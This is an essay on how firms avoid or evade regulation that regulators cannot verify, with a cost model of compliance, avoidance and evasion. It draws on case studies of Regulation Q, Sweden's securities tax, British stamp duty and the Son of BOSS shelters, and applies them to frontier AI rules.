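# Regulatory Adaptation and Evasion under Information Asymmetry: Can Rules on Frontier AI Remain Effective?

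## Why firms adapt to rules the regulator cannot check

Frontier AI regulation is the law that governs frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of it operates under information asymmetry, meaning that the developer knows the facts that decide whether it complies and the regulator does not. Tax authorities and bank supervisors have long worked under the same condition. The taxpayers and firms they oversee have sometimes obeyed the rules, sometimes rearranged their affairs so that the rules no longer applied to them, and sometimes broken the rules and hidden it.

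A law might require a developer to report serious safety failures in a model that it uses only internally. Customers never see the model, the logs are on the developer's own servers, and the people who notice a failure are its employees. If no report arrives, the regulator cannot tell whether there was no failure or the developer did not report one. The same problem arises when a developer must report how much computing power it used in a training run or what a pre-release test showed. How will developers respond to such rules, and can the rules remain effective?

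### What the regulator does not know

Part of what a regulator may not know is what kind of firm or model it is dealing with, which economists call hidden information. Two developers may publish equally reassuring documents when only one is careful, and two models of similar size may differ considerably in what they enable a user to do. Hidden information matters most where a law sorts firms or models into classes, because the firm usually supplies the facts used to classify them.

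A developer may promise to run certain tests before its staff start using a new model, but an outsider cannot see whether the staff ran them, ran them in full, or stopped when the results began to look bad. Economists call this kind of unobservable conduct hidden action, and the usual remedies are inspections, record-keeping duties and whistleblower protection.

Sometimes the developer doesn't know the relevant facts either. It may not know whether its model has a dangerous ability, because no test has yet revealed it. This is shared ignorance rather than information asymmetry, and the threat of a fine cannot make a firm disclose what it does not know. A badly drafted reporting duty can even discourage firms from finding out. If a company must report only the dangers it knows about, it has a reason not to look for others. The asymmetry then returns, because the regulator cannot observe how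 hard the company looked.

### Avoidance, evasion and related terms

Adaptation is any change a firm makes in response to a rule, including honest compliance and lobbying to change the rule. Avoidance means following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Evasion means breaking a rule and hiding the breach. In *An Evasive Topic*, a survey of the theory of tax evasion, Agnar Sandmo distinguishes avoidance from evasion by disclosure. A taxpayer who uses a loophole must report his transactions openly and accurately to get the reduction he claims, whereas an evader tries to keep the tax office from finding out. Sandmo adds that a taxpayer can bend the rules on avoidance so far that he crosses into evasion.

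Regulatory arbitrage is a form of avoidance in which a firm restructures an activity, with little change to its substance, so that a lighter rule applies. The legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman describes two routes in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (2019). A firm can exploit differences between jurisdictions, as Facebook did when it moved responsibility for the data of 1.5 billion users from its Irish office to its American headquarters shortly before the EU's data protection regulation took effect. Or it can exploit differences between legal categories within one jurisdiction, as Uber did by treating its drivers as independent contractors rather than employees.

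Uber also deceived officials. Its Greyball software identified those who were posing as customers to gather evidence, showed them a fake version of the app and blocked them from booking rides. Greyball worked only as long as the officials did not know about it, whereas the contractor classification was public and anyone could contest it in court. Many cases are harder to classify, and Pollman notes that the legal scholar Leo Katz coined the word "avoision" for conduct that might be either avoidance or evasion.

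Erosion is a rule's loss of effect over time from any cause, including avoidance, evasion, political weakening, and technical change that was not aimed at the rule. Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule specifies in advance what it requires, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, while a standard states a general duty, such as driving with reasonable care, and leaves a court or regulator to decide afterwards whether someone met it. There is a long-running dispute over which better resists erosion.

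### The firm's choice

A small model shows why a firm might choose one response over another. Suppose that obeying a rule costs the firm C. Evasion costs p × F on average, where p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty. Avoidance costs A, which covers the lawyers, the engineers and the inconvenience of an arrangement that the firm would not otherwise have chosen. To this the firm must add q × C, where q is the chance that it has to comply after all, because a court rejects the arrangement or the legislature closes the gap. A firm that looks only at expected cost picks the smallest of these:

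- compliance: C
- evasion: p × F
- avoidance: A + q × C

Let C = 100, F = 500, p = 0.1, A = 10 and q = 0.2. Compliance then costs 100, evasion 50 and avoidance 10 + 20 = 30, so the firm chooses avoidance.

Legislators often raise the penalty when they find that a rule is not working. If F rises from 500 to 2,000, evasion costs 200 and no longer pays. Avoidance still costs 30, because a firm that keeps to the letter of the rule has committed no offence and cannot be fined. If legislators instead close loopholes without improving detection, so that q rises to 0.5 while F stays at 500, avoidance costs 60 and evasion 50. The firm's cheapest course is then to break the rule and hide it.

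| Change from the starting values | Comply | Evade | Avoid | Cheapest course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 30 | Avoid |
| F = 2,000 | 100 | 200 | 30 | Avoid |
| q = 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 60 | Evade |
| q = 0.95 and p = 0.3 | 100 | 150 | 105 | Comply |

Compliance is the cheapest course only if p × F exceeds C and A exceeds (1 − q) × C. If the other starting values stay the same, the first condition holds if the penalty is above 1,000 or the detection chance is above 0.2. The second holds if the avoidance cost is above 80 or q is above 0.9.

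The value of p depends on what the regulator can see. If the only evidence is in the developer's own logs, p might be 0.01, and the penalty would have to exceed 10,000, a hundred times the cost of compliance, to make evasion unprofitable. Few legislatures would enact such a penalty, and a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Very heavy penalties also do harm. Adam Smith, quoted by Sandmo, observed in 1776 that forfeitures often ruin the people who try unsuccessfully to evade a tax, and that the community then loses the benefit of their capital.

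Information also affects q, and here AI differs from taxation. A taxpayer who uses a loophole files a return that shows it, so the tax office has a chance to object. A developer that arranges a training run to fall just below a legal threshold may have nothing to file. The regulator might never learn of the arrangement, which alone would keep q low.

The model covers only one decision, assumes p and q are known, and leaves out conscience and reputation.

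### Where the model comes from

The evasion half of this arithmetic derives from a 1972 paper by Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo, which Sandmo credits with starting the formal theory of tax evasion. They treated the taxpayer as an investor. Reported income is like a safe asset because the tax on it is certain. Unreported income is like a risky asset because it goes untaxed if the tax office misses it and is taxed at a penalty rate if the office finds it.

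Write W for true income, t for the tax rate, e for the amount that the taxpayer hides and θ for the penalty rate, which is higher than t. If the tax office finds nothing, the taxpayer keeps

Y = (1 − t)W + te

and if it finds the hidden amount, he keeps

Z = (1 − t)W − (θ − t)e.

Suppose a taxpayer earns 100, faces a tax rate of 30% and hides 20 of his income. He keeps 76 if he is not caught. If he is caught, he pays a penalty rate of 60% on the hidden income instead of the normal tax, and keeps 64. He would have kept 70 by declaring everything. He chooses the amount to hide, e, to maximise his expected utility, (1 − p)U(Y) + pU(Z), where p is the probability of being caught, Y is what he keeps if he is not caught, Z is what he keeps if he is, and U is a utility function that reflects his dislike of risk.

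Two results carry over directly to the regulation of firms. Taxpayers hide less income when detection is more likely, and also when the penalty is higher. The effect of the tax rate is ambiguous. A higher rate makes hiding income more rewarding, but it also leaves the taxpayer poorer, and economists usually assume that people take fewer risks as they become poorer.

The taxpayer hides some income whenever t > pθ, meaning that the tax on an extra unit of income exceeds the expected penalty for concealing it. This is the comparison of C with p × F, made for each unit of income. Risk aversion affects how much he hides but not whether he hides anything. The firm in the numerical example cares only about average outcomes, which is closer to the model in a 1973 article by T. N. Srinivasan that Sandmo mentions as the version without risk aversion.

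Critics have objected that the condition predicts far more cheating than seems to occur. If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, everyone should cheat whenever the chance of detection is below one half. Realistic audit rates are well below one in ten, yet most people do not seem to cheat. Sandmo offers several replies. Taxpayers may overestimate the chance of an audit, and there is some evidence that they do. They may also feel guilty about hiding income. When he adds this to the model, the tax must exceed the expected penalty by a wider margin before evasion becomes attractive. The most important reply for regulation is that in most Western countries employers report wages directly to the tax office, so an employee who understates his wage is virtually certain to be found out (p is about 1), whatever the audit rate.

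The theory describes individuals. A company can spread risk and hire specialists, so it comes closer than an individual to the calculating actor in the model. But it can seldom hide anything without its employees' cooperation, and any of them could inform the regulator.

### What limits avoidance

Since penalties do not deter avoidance, its limits have to come from A and q. Pollman bases her account of these limits on "Regulatory Arbitrage" (2010) by the tax scholar Victor Fleischer, which she treats as the most notable work on the question. Fleischer describes the government as a third party to every business deal, with its terms set in advance by statutes and regulations. The government normally cannot change these terms during the negotiation, but the buyer and seller can restructure the deal to suit them, and the government loses what they save.

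Such rearrangement has a price. In one of Fleischer's examples, a company that would be best governed under Delaware law incorporates in Bermuda to save tax. It accepts a worse structure, and it does so rationally as long as the tax saved exceeds the extra cost. Fleischer lists five constraints on this kind of planning:

- Legal constraints are anti-avoidance clauses, provisions that look through a legal form, and tests of whether a transaction has economic substance. In the model they raise q.
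- Transaction costs are the costs of searching, bargaining and monitoring that an unusual structure brings with it. They raise A.
- Professional constraints come from a law firm's wish to protect its reputation.
- Ethical constraints are the lawyer's own scruples about a scheme that is lawful but aggressive.
- Political constraints concern the goodwill that a company needs, and may use up, when it seeks official approval or favourable treatment.

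Of the five constraints, Fleischer found the professional and ethical ones almost trivial in practice, given how common arbitrage is. He also argued that large, well-governed companies with elite law firms and political connections are less constrained than start-ups and plan more aggressively, so that much regulation is close to optional for these companies. His evidence was existing research on tax planning, case studies and conversations with about a dozen New York lawyers he already knew, which he offered as illustration, not data. Still, if he is right about which companies can avoid regulation, frontier developers are among them. He did not condemn all arbitrage, since avoiding a harmful regulation may leave society better off.

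Another constraint, Pollman adds, is that laws come in bundles. A company that moves abroad to escape one statute also changes its courts, labour market and access to capital, so the move may not be worthwhile. She also points to public acceptance of a business, which she calls social licence. Uber lost it in 2017 after a series of scandals. London's transport authority refused to renew the company's operating licence, citing the use of Greyball by parts of the Uber group to evade enforcement in other jurisdictions. Uber won the operating licence back in 2018, for a shorter term than normal, after agreeing to new local leadership, a system for reporting alleged crimes and an independent board for its British operations.

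Social licence constrains a company only where people can see what it is doing, as Pollman points out. Londoners could see Uber's cars, and journalists could interview its drivers. The public has no comparable view of a training run or an internal test, so social licence is probably weakest for the conduct that AI rules most need to govern.

### Regulation Q and the cycle of avoidance

So far we have assumed that the rule stays fixed while the firm makes its choice. In practice, regulators respond to what firms do, and firms respond again. The banking economist Edward Kane called this sequence of regulation, avoidance and re-regulation the regulatory dialectic. In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, he used it to explain what happened to American banks and savings institutions in the 1960s and 1970s. He added that two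 outside forces disturbed the process, the accelerating change in banking technology and markets and the uncertainty about how fast they would change next.

The best-known case is Regulation Q, the Federal Reserve's limit on the interest that banks could pay depositors. The Banking Act of 1933 banned interest on checking accounts and empowered the Federal Reserve to cap rates on savings. The cap had little effect until inflation pushed market rates well above it. In 1981, short-term Treasury bills at times yielded more than 15%, while an ordinary savings account at a commercial bank could pay no more than 5.25%.

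From 1973, large depositors could avoid the ceilings by buying certificates of deposit of $100,000 or more, which were now exempt. Small savers could not afford these, but money market funds, which first appeared in the United States in 1971, pooled their money, bought Treasury bills, large certificates and other short-term debt, and passed on the yield. Many funds let customers write cheques, and a holding looked to savers much like a bank account, but in law it was a share in an investment fund, so Regulation Q did not apply. Such funds held roughly $4 billion at the end of 1977 and more than $180 billion at the end of 1981.

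This was arbitrage between legal categories, and the structure of American financial law encouraged it. Kane's *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry* describes that structure as meant to keep types of financial firm clearly separate by restricting what each could own and do. A cap that applies to only one type of firm gives customers a reason to move to another.

The authorities responded in 1978 by allowing banks to offer six-month certificates with a rate tied to Treasury bills, but only to savers with at least $10,000. In March 1980 the Federal Reserve briefly imposed a reserve requirement on the growth of the funds. That same month Congress ordered the ceilings to be phased out over six years, and in 1982 it authorised a bank account designed to compete directly with the funds. Money flowed back to the banks in 1983. The last ceilings on savings rates expired in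 1986, although the ban on interest for ordinary business checking accounts lasted until 2011.

The funds advertised openly, and regulators could follow their growth in published figures. But no rule covered the new product, and the authorities needed most of a decade to decide what to do about it. Inflation was also a major cause of the cap's erosion, since with market rates at 4% the cap would have cost savers little and the funds would have had little to offer. An AI regulator faces the kind of fast technical change that Kane described, and it may also have to notice the avoidance before it can begin to respond.

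### The same choices in frontier AI

Hugo Roger Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, expects AI companies to respond to regulation in much the same ways. He argues that where duties grow with a system's assessed risk, firms will reduce their formal exposure more than the actual danger, move functions into other organisations or jurisdictions, pass risk on to downstream users, and replace a regulated practice with a similar but less visible one. They may also split or rebrand a system so that it falls outside a category. Paz presents no data, so his list is best read as a set of predictions. He also claims that better risk categories cannot repair such regulation, because the fault lies in treating risk as a fixed property of a system. This seems too strong as a general claim about rules with fixed categories. Wage taxes also rely on fixed categories, yet by Sandmo's account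 most employees have little room to cheat, because the tax office gets its facts from someone other than the taxpayer.

Three bodies of law on frontier AI test these predictions. United States export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and they depend on knowing where the chips end up. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and uses training compute as a first indication of which models those are. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents, including some that only the developer can see.

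## Sweden's tax on securities trading and Britain's stamp duty

Paz predicts that AI companies will move regulated activities abroad or replace them with similar ones that the rules do not cover. Investors did both when Sweden taxed securities trading in the 1980s, and the tax lasted less than eight years. Britain taxed share trading throughout the same period and kept its tax. Stock exchanges record their trading volume, so economists could measure much of investors' response.

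### Sweden's tax from 1984 to 1991

In January 1984 Sweden began taxing share trades, charging the buyer and the seller 0.5% each. Barr and Sellin, two economists at Sweden's central bank, give the budget deficit as the main economic reason in *Throwing sand in the gears*. Resentment of the financial sector also played a part. Campbell and Froot (1994), in *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes*, report that the tax's supporters objected to the high pay of bright young people for work that seemed unproductive, and that parliament passed the tax against the finance ministry's wishes.

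Parliament doubled the rates in July 1986. Early in 1987 it emerged that the city of Stockholm had lost 450 million kronor on interest-rate futures and options, and the insurer Folksam 300 million. Folksam's chairman, Stig Malm, also led the trade union council. The council then proposed a tax on the money market. From January 1989 the government taxed bonds, Treasury bills and their derivatives, at rates that rose with the time left to maturity. The table shows the total tax an investor paid on buying a security and later selling it.

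| From | Shares | Bonds with five years or more to run |
|---|---|---|
| January 1984 | 1% | none |
| July 1986 | 2% | none |
| January 1989 | 2% | 0.03% |
| April 1990 | 2% | none |
| January 1991 | 1% | none |
| December 1991 | none | none |

The finance ministry had expected the tax on bonds and bills to raise 1,500 million kronor a year. Campbell and Froot put the actual yield at about 50 million a year on average, and 80 million in 1989. Their estimate is open to some doubt. *Motion till riksdagen 1989/90:Sk42*, a Left party motion by Bäckström against abolishing the tax, cites a government estimate that abolition would cost about 400 million kronor, which is still little more than a quarter of the forecast.

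The tax on shares raised much more, about 2.2 billion kronor in 1989, according to *Motion till riksdagen 1989/90:Sk41*, a conservative motion by Lundgren to abolish the tax immediately. Lundgren argued that the state still lost money overall, because the fall in Stockholm trading had cost it about 3 billion kronor in company and capital gains taxes. His estimate came from an association that promoted share ownership. Its baseline was the first half of 1986, after a steep rise in the market, so the tax may explain only part of the loss.

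### Moving the trade abroad

The share tax was in effect a tax on Swedish brokers' services. Sizeable trades within Sweden required a registered Swedish broker, and a trade was normally taxable because it used one. But investors could also trade Ericsson or Volvo shares in London. Suppose an American pension fund bought 10 million kronor of Ericsson shares after the 1986 increase and later sold them at the same price. It paid 200,000 kronor in tax if it used a Stockholm broker and none if it used a London broker.

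Foreign investors who used a London broker broke no rule, so this was avoidance, although Campbell and Froot sometimes call it evasion. The practice became routine within a few years. Campbell and Froot found that the average tax a group of large American institutions paid on buying and selling Swedish shares fell from 1.36% in 1987 to 0.26% in 1990, although the legal rate stayed at 2%. The institutions' total trading in Swedish shares hardly changed.

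Swedish investors could not do this so easily. They had to set up a company or residence abroad, and the state charged three times the normal tax on money they moved offshore. Campbell and Froot conclude that these investors tended to trade less instead. Critics of speculation wanted this result, though it came mostly from the investors who could not leave.

Estimates of how much trading left Sweden vary widely. Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*, found that large proportions moved to London when the rate rose to 2%. He also found that share prices and turnover fell after the tax was introduced but volatility did not, which suggests that the tax didn't calm the market as hoped. Campbell and Froot's figures cover a group of large companies and start only in 1988. On average, Stockholm handled 61% of the trading in these companies' shares in 1988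 and 52% in 1991. London accounted for most of the rest, since New York's volume was small. For Ericsson, the most heavily traded company, Stockholm's share was only 27% in 1988 and 23% in 1989.

These are simple averages, in which a lightly traded company counts as much as Ericsson, so the share of total value that had moved could be larger. Lundgren's motion gives totals by value. In 1987, about 30 billion kronor of Swedish shares changed hands abroad and 125 billion in Stockholm. In 1989, the totals were 75 billion abroad and 108 billion in Stockholm, so the foreign share rose from 19% to 41% in two years. The motion also quotes the Stockholm exchange's board as saying that 80% of Swedish share trading took place abroad, about twice the share implied by the motion's own table.

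### Switching to an untaxed instrument

The bond tax was far lower, but trading fell much more sharply. In the tax's first week, bond trading was about 85% below its average for the summer of 1987, and trading in futures on bonds and bills was about 98% below. Options trading nearly stopped. Part of the fall came before the tax took effect, probably because traders did not want to hold contracts that would soon be hard to sell. Barr and Sellin report that money market turnover fell from about 1,750 billion kronor in 1988 to 532 billion in 1989.

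Even a 0.03% tax can add up for investors who trade bonds very often. An investor who bought and sold 100 million kronor of five-year bonds every trading day would pay 30,000 kronor a day, or 7.5 million over a year of 250 trading days. That is 7.5% of the sum invested, which gave frequent traders a strong reason to look for an alternative.

In this case the alternatives were in Sweden. Some investors switched to debentures, a form of debt that the tax did not cover. Others bought variable-rate notes, which they could trade directly without a broker. Users of futures, standard contracts that fix a price now for a later date, turned to forward-rate agreements. In a forward-rate agreement, two parties privately fix an interest rate for a future period and later settle the difference from the market rate in cash. If they agree on 12% for three months on a notional 100 million kronor, and the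 market rate turns out to be 11%, one pays the other about 250,000 kronor. A futures contract on short-term bills could give nearly the same result, but the government taxed only the futures contract. By mid-1989 dealers had standardised forward-rate agreements to expire on the same dates as the futures.

Campbell and Froot found that little bond trading moved to other countries. They attribute this to the small number of foreign investors in the Swedish money market and to the ease with which anyone could write a forward contract in Sweden. In the first section's cost model, the avoidance cost A was close to zero for bond traders and foreign shareholders, but higher for Swedish shareholders.

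### Why Britain's stamp duty lasted

Britain introduced stamp duty in 1694 and still had it in 2016, when *Financial transaction taxes in theory and practice* appeared in the *National Tax Journal*. The rate on shares was 2% from 1974 until 1984, when the government cut it to 1%. The government cut it again, to 0.5%, in October 1986. Only the buyer pays. The duty on shares raised £830 million in the financial year 1992–93. A 0.5% charge on all British shares traded in London in 1992 would have raised nearly £1,085 million. Campbell and Froot attribute the gap to exemptions, including those for charities and for market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell.

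The duty is a tax on registering a new owner. Historically, a transfer of shares took legal effect only when the document carried an official stamp. An American who buys shares in a British company through a broker in New York still needs to become their legal owner, so using a foreign broker does not remove the duty. Buyers also have a reason to pay without being inspected, because an unstamped transfer does not give them good title to the shares. However, Campbell and Froot note that, for practical reasons, the British authorities do not try to collect stamp duty reserve tax, a newer tax that accompanies the duty, on trades between two foreign investors.

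The American institutions that had largely escaped the Swedish tax paid close to the full 0.5% on British shares. This comparison somewhat overstates how hard the British duty was to avoid, because the data leave out derivatives and American depositary receipts. These receipts are certificates that a bank issues against shares it holds, and investors can trade them while the bank remains the registered owner of the shares.

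The authorities had anticipated this device. They charge a one-off 1.5%, three times the normal rate, when shares enter a depositary scheme, so a receipt saves tax only if it changes hands more than three times. Even so, receipts made up 16% of the combined trading in British shares and receipts in the second half of 1992. The authorities also charge 1.5% when someone converts registered shares into bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper. In 1986 the government introduced stamp duty reserve tax to catch deals that the older duty missed, such as shares that an investor bought and resold within one two-week settlement period.

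### Contracts for difference and other leaks

An investor can gain or lose from changes in a share's price without owning the share. In a contract for difference, a customer and a provider agree that one will pay the other the change in the share's price between two dates. On a contract for £10,000 of shares, the customer receives £800 if the price rises by 8% and pays £800 if it falls by 8%. Buying the shares would incur £50 in duty, but the contract incurs none because no share changes hands between the customer and the provider. The customer gets no shareholder's vote, which will not matter to many short-term traders.

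The provider may buy the shares to protect itself if the price rises. If it is exempt as an intermediary, the Treasury collects nothing from either party. Campbell and Froot describe this arrangement for dealers in share options, who could buy shares free of duty to cover their positions. They also report that trading in futures on the main British share index rose by 52% in 1992, although some of that increase might have come from market growth that would have happened without any tax.

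The duty has also imposed a cost on those who still pay it. Bond, Hawkins and Klemm (2005), in *Stamp Duty on Shares and Its Effect on Share Prices*, found that when governments announced cuts in the duty, the prices of frequently traded shares rose relative to those of less frequently traded ones. That would make sense if buyers had been paying less for shares they expected to be taxed repeatedly.

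Britain's duty also survived partly by luck. In 1990 the government announced that it would abolish the duty once the London Stock Exchange introduced Taurus, an electronic settlement system. The project collapsed in 1993, and the duty stayed.

### Information, jurisdiction or design?

Swedish officials knew that trading was moving to London but could not tax it under the law as it stood, so lack of information does not explain the tax's failure. The state collected the tax through registered brokers, and newspapers and members of parliament could follow the move in published figures.

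Jurisdiction partly explains why the tax on shares failed, because Sweden could not make London brokers collect it. But Ericsson was a Swedish company, and parliament could have taxed the transfer of ownership in its shares, as Britain did with its own companies. Jurisdiction does not explain why the bond tax failed, since most of the trading did not leave Sweden. Both taxes had the same design flaw. Campbell and Froot argue that a transaction tax fails when there is a close untaxed substitute for what it taxes. Share traders could use London brokers instead of Stockholm ones, and bond traders could use forwards instead of futures.

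Britain tied the duty to legal title to shares in British companies, which buyers needed and could not get elsewhere. Other governments have similar leverage, such as control over access to their consumers, which the EU relies on to regulate foreign AI developers.

Better design would have helped less with bonds and derivatives. Taxing all instruments with the same payoff equally is hard because a trader can imitate a share by repeatedly buying and selling options on it. If the government taxes each option purchase, that trader pays many times, while someone who buys one option as insurance pays once. No single rate treats both fairly compared with a buyer of the share itself. A tax on market price would also miss futures, whose price is zero when the parties sign them. Sweden dealt with that by taxing the notional amount, but traders then moved to forwards. René Stulz, commenting on Campbell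 and Froot's chapter, adds that governments can easily tax share transfers but not deals made privately outside an exchange. A wider Swedish tax would therefore have faced the information problem that the narrower one mostly avoided.

Differences in rate and scope also weaken the comparison with Britain. At its height, the Swedish tax took 2% from an investor who bought and sold a share, four times the British charge, and Britain did not tax bonds. Britain did charge 2% until 1984, but Campbell and Froot suggest it may have cut the rate because investors were finding more ways to avoid the duty. If so, the duty lasted partly because governments kept lowering the rate, which gave investors less reason to avoid it.

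Some of the decline in Stockholm would probably have happened anyway. London reformed its stock market in 1986, which made trading there cheaper. Lundgren acknowledged this but still thought the Swedish tax was the main cause. Sweden also lifted most of its currency controls in 1989, which made it easier to trade abroad. According to Bäckström's motion, the government had conceded that the fall in money market activity had no straightforward connection with the tax, since activity was falling internationally and the state was borrowing less. But the recovery in trading after abolition suggests that the tax mattered a great deal. For shares the recovery was modest at first. Stockholm's average share of trading rose from 52% in 1991 to 56% in 1992, and Campbell and Froot have no figures from before 1984 to show what level was normal.

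People still cite Sweden's experience when arguing about new taxes. IRSG's *Position paper on Financial Transaction taxes* (2013), a statement from the financial industry, cited it when warning that securities trading in countries such as Spain could shrink by up to 85%. Intelligence Capital's *Improving resilience increasing revenue* (2017), a campaign report that discusses extending the British duty to derivatives, calls it a myth that Sweden proved such taxes unworkable. According to Campbell and Froot, the 85% fall was in Swedish bond trading during the first week of the tax, so it is a poor guide to what a tax on shares would do.

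## Tax shelters, offshore accounts and income reported by third parties

Swedish officials could track avoidance of their tax through published trading figures. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, had no such figures for the tax shelters that accountants and lawyers sold in the late 1990s. These shelters were arrangements with little or no purpose beyond reducing the buyer's tax. Advisers had long devised them for individual clients on request. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003) that leading firms had begun to design standard shelters and market them to many buyers at once. The accounting firm KPMG listed more than 500 "active tax products".

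### How Son of BOSS created a loss

Son of BOSS was a family of shelters for people with a large gain to hide from tax, often from selling a business. It was named after an older shelter, BOSS ("bond and options sales strategy"). Every version inflated the investor's basis, the amount that tax law treats as the cost of an asset. Someone who sells an asset for less than its basis has a loss, so an inflated basis produces a loss on paper.

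KPMG sold its main version, BLIPS, to 186 people between about October 1999 and October 2000. The Senate staff describe a typical client with a gain of $20 million:

1. The client set up a company and put $1.4 million into it.
2. The company took a bank loan with a stated principal of $50 million at 16% interest, about twice the market rate. In return for the high interest, the bank paid the company another $20 million at the start, a "loan premium".
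3. The company put all $71.4 million into a partnership with two affiliates of Presidio, an investment firm. The partnership took over the debt.
4. A side contract with the bank brought the interest back to the market rate. The partnership changed most of the money into euros, with a contract to change it back, and the bank made sure that little of it was ever at risk.
5. After 60 to 180 days the company left the partnership, which repaid the bank in full, premium included.

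When a partnership takes over a partner's debt, tax law treats the partner as having received money, which lowers the partner's basis. The promoters subtracted only the stated principal and left out the premium, although the partnership had to repay both.

| $ million | Promoters' calculation | With the premium counted as debt |
|---|---|---|
| Cash put into the partnership | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Debt the partnership took over | 50.0 | 70.0 |
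| Basis | 21.4 | 1.4 |

The client then claimed a loss of about $21.4 million. The true cost was at most $1.4 million, mostly fees. KPMG put the tax benefit at 20% to 45% of the loss, so a client who bought a $20 million loss saved between $4 million and $9 million. In the first section's cost model, with C at $4 million and A at $1.4 million, the shelter paid unless the chance of having to hand over the tax was above 65%. That calculation leaves out penalties, but KPMG and a law firm also gave clients letters, which could help them escape penalties, stating that the loss would "more likely than not" survive a challenge.

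Other versions used options. In an example from the IRS notice *Tax Avoidance Using Artificially High Basis* (2000), an investor buys options for $1,000 and sells nearly identical ones for slightly less. He moves both positions into a partnership, counts the $1,000 as basis, and ignores what he owes under the options he sold. Ignoring that obligation had some support in case law. According to a later court opinion in Tax Notes, the Tax Court had ruled in *Helmer* (1975) that such obligations were too uncertain to affect basis.

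### What the IRS saw, and when

A partnership pays no income tax. Its gains and losses pass to the partners' returns, where a loss from the Son of BOSS shelter could appear as a reduction in sales, a cost of goods sold or a capital loss. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration says in its 2006 review, *The Settlement Initiative for Investors in a Variety of Bond and Option Sales Strategies*, that this made the shelter very hard to find by screening returns one at a time.

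Some promoters made it harder still by telling clients to run both the real gain and the artificial loss through a trust and report only the difference. A client with a $20 million gain and a loss of nearly the same size would then report almost nothing, although the rules required a separate entry for each. One KPMG specialist warned colleagues in 1998 that the firm was filing "misleading, and perhaps false, returns". Under Sandmo's test, which depends on disclosure, a client who reported the loss openly was attempting avoidance, while one who knowingly used the trust to hide it was engaged in evasion.

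The IRS first learned of Son of BOSS from irregularities in audits and from a confidential informant. IRS officials told the inspector general that promoters invented the scheme to get around a December 1999 notice against the original BOSS. This cannot be the whole explanation, since KPMG started selling BLIPS, a version of Son of BOSS, about two months before that notice.

In August 2000, about ten months after KPMG's first sales, the IRS declared the losses invalid and put the scheme on its list of suspect transactions. Recovering the money took far longer. The IRS investigated 36 promoters to get their client lists and identify the buyers. After identifying an investor, it took an average of 877 days to finish the examination and assess the tax, but the law generally allowed only three years from the filing of a return. By July 2005 the deadline had passed for 71 returns, and $21.9 million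 in tax had been lost, before interest and penalties.

Investors later won much more in court. The IRS had argued that inflating the basis amounted to leaving out income, which would have given it six years to assess the tax. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Home Concrete* (2012). Wright (2012) describes the ruling as a $1 billion windfall for people who had used the shelter. Congress changed the rule in 2015.

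### The settlement and the KPMG case

The IRS estimated that Son of BOSS investors had understated their tax by more than $6 billion. In May 2004 it offered them a settlement. Investors who accepted had to give up the whole loss, but they could deduct the fees they had paid to promoters. They also had to pay a penalty of 10% or 20% unless they had already disclosed the transaction. Those who refused faced a 40% penalty. In a March 2005 news release, the IRS reported that 1,165 of just over 1,800 participants had joined the settlement and paid $3.2 billion, including one who paid more than $100 million. The total eventually reached about $4 billion, according to Financial Advisor's *Tax Problems Plague Son of Boss Participants*.

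This was a large recovery for a programme that cost about $36 million to run. The recovery also depended on the client lists, because investors came forward knowing that the IRS had their names or soon would. A follow-up by the inspector general, *Despite the Success Achieved, the Son of Boss Settlement Had Little Impact*, suggests that the settlement did little to change how investors met their other tax obligations.

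The law already required promoters to register shelters with the IRS before selling them, but KPMG never registered one. Frontline's *KPMG Exhibits* reproduces a May 1998 memo in which a senior tax specialist at the firm recommended against registering OPIS, the shelter that BLIPS later replaced, even assuming the law required it. He wrote that an average sale would bring KPMG $360,000 in fees, while the penalty for not registering would be at most $31,000. He added that the IRS was making little effort to enforce the rule and that no competitor registered the products it sold to individuals.

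The memo's reasoning is almost exactly that of the Allingham and Sandmo model. Detection hardly mattered, because KPMG would have lost less than 9% of its fee even if it had been certain of getting caught.

In August 2005 KPMG admitted to a fraud that had produced at least $11 billion in false losses. The IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005) breaks the payment into $100 million for failing to register shelters, $128 million in fees from four of them, and $228 million for tax the government could no longer collect because KPMG had been slow to hand over documents. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if KPMG complied with terms that included an outside monitor and a permanent ban on pre-packaged tax products, and they dropped it in 2007.

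KPMG's admissions did not settle the guilt of its staff. Prosecutors charged nine people that August and others later. According to the law firm Wood LLP, a judge threw out the charges against 13 former KPMG employees because the government had pressed the firm to stop paying their legal fees. In 2008 a jury convicted two other former KPMG tax specialists and an outside lawyer.

### Making promoters report their schemes

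Governments began by trying to learn about shelters sooner. American regulations of 2003 required taxpayers to disclose six types of transaction. One type was any transaction the same as or similar to a scheme on an IRS list, which had 27 entries by October 2003. The other five had features common in shelters, such as a promise of confidentiality, a refund if the tax benefit failed, or a very large loss. Promoters had to register schemes and keep client lists for the IRS.

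Before Congress raised the penalties in 2004, a promoter of an abusive shelter risked a fine of $1,000, which Senator Carl Levin called "a big joke" in the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Urges Crackdown on Tax Shelter Abuse*. The new penalty for failing to report a listed scheme was the greater of $200,000 or half the promoter's income from it, with the half rising to three quarters if the failure was intentional. For an intentional failure, the penalty on the average OPIS sale would have been $270,000, still less than the fee. But Congress set a separate penalty of half the promoter's income for false statements about a scheme's tax benefits, and the two penalties together can exceed the promoter's income from the scheme.

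Britain introduced its own rules, the Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS), in August 2004. A promoter must normally explain a new scheme to the tax authority within days of offering it. The authority issues a reference number, which every user must put on their tax return. The number lets the authority trace a return to the scheme and its other users, which the Son of BOSS returns did not allow.

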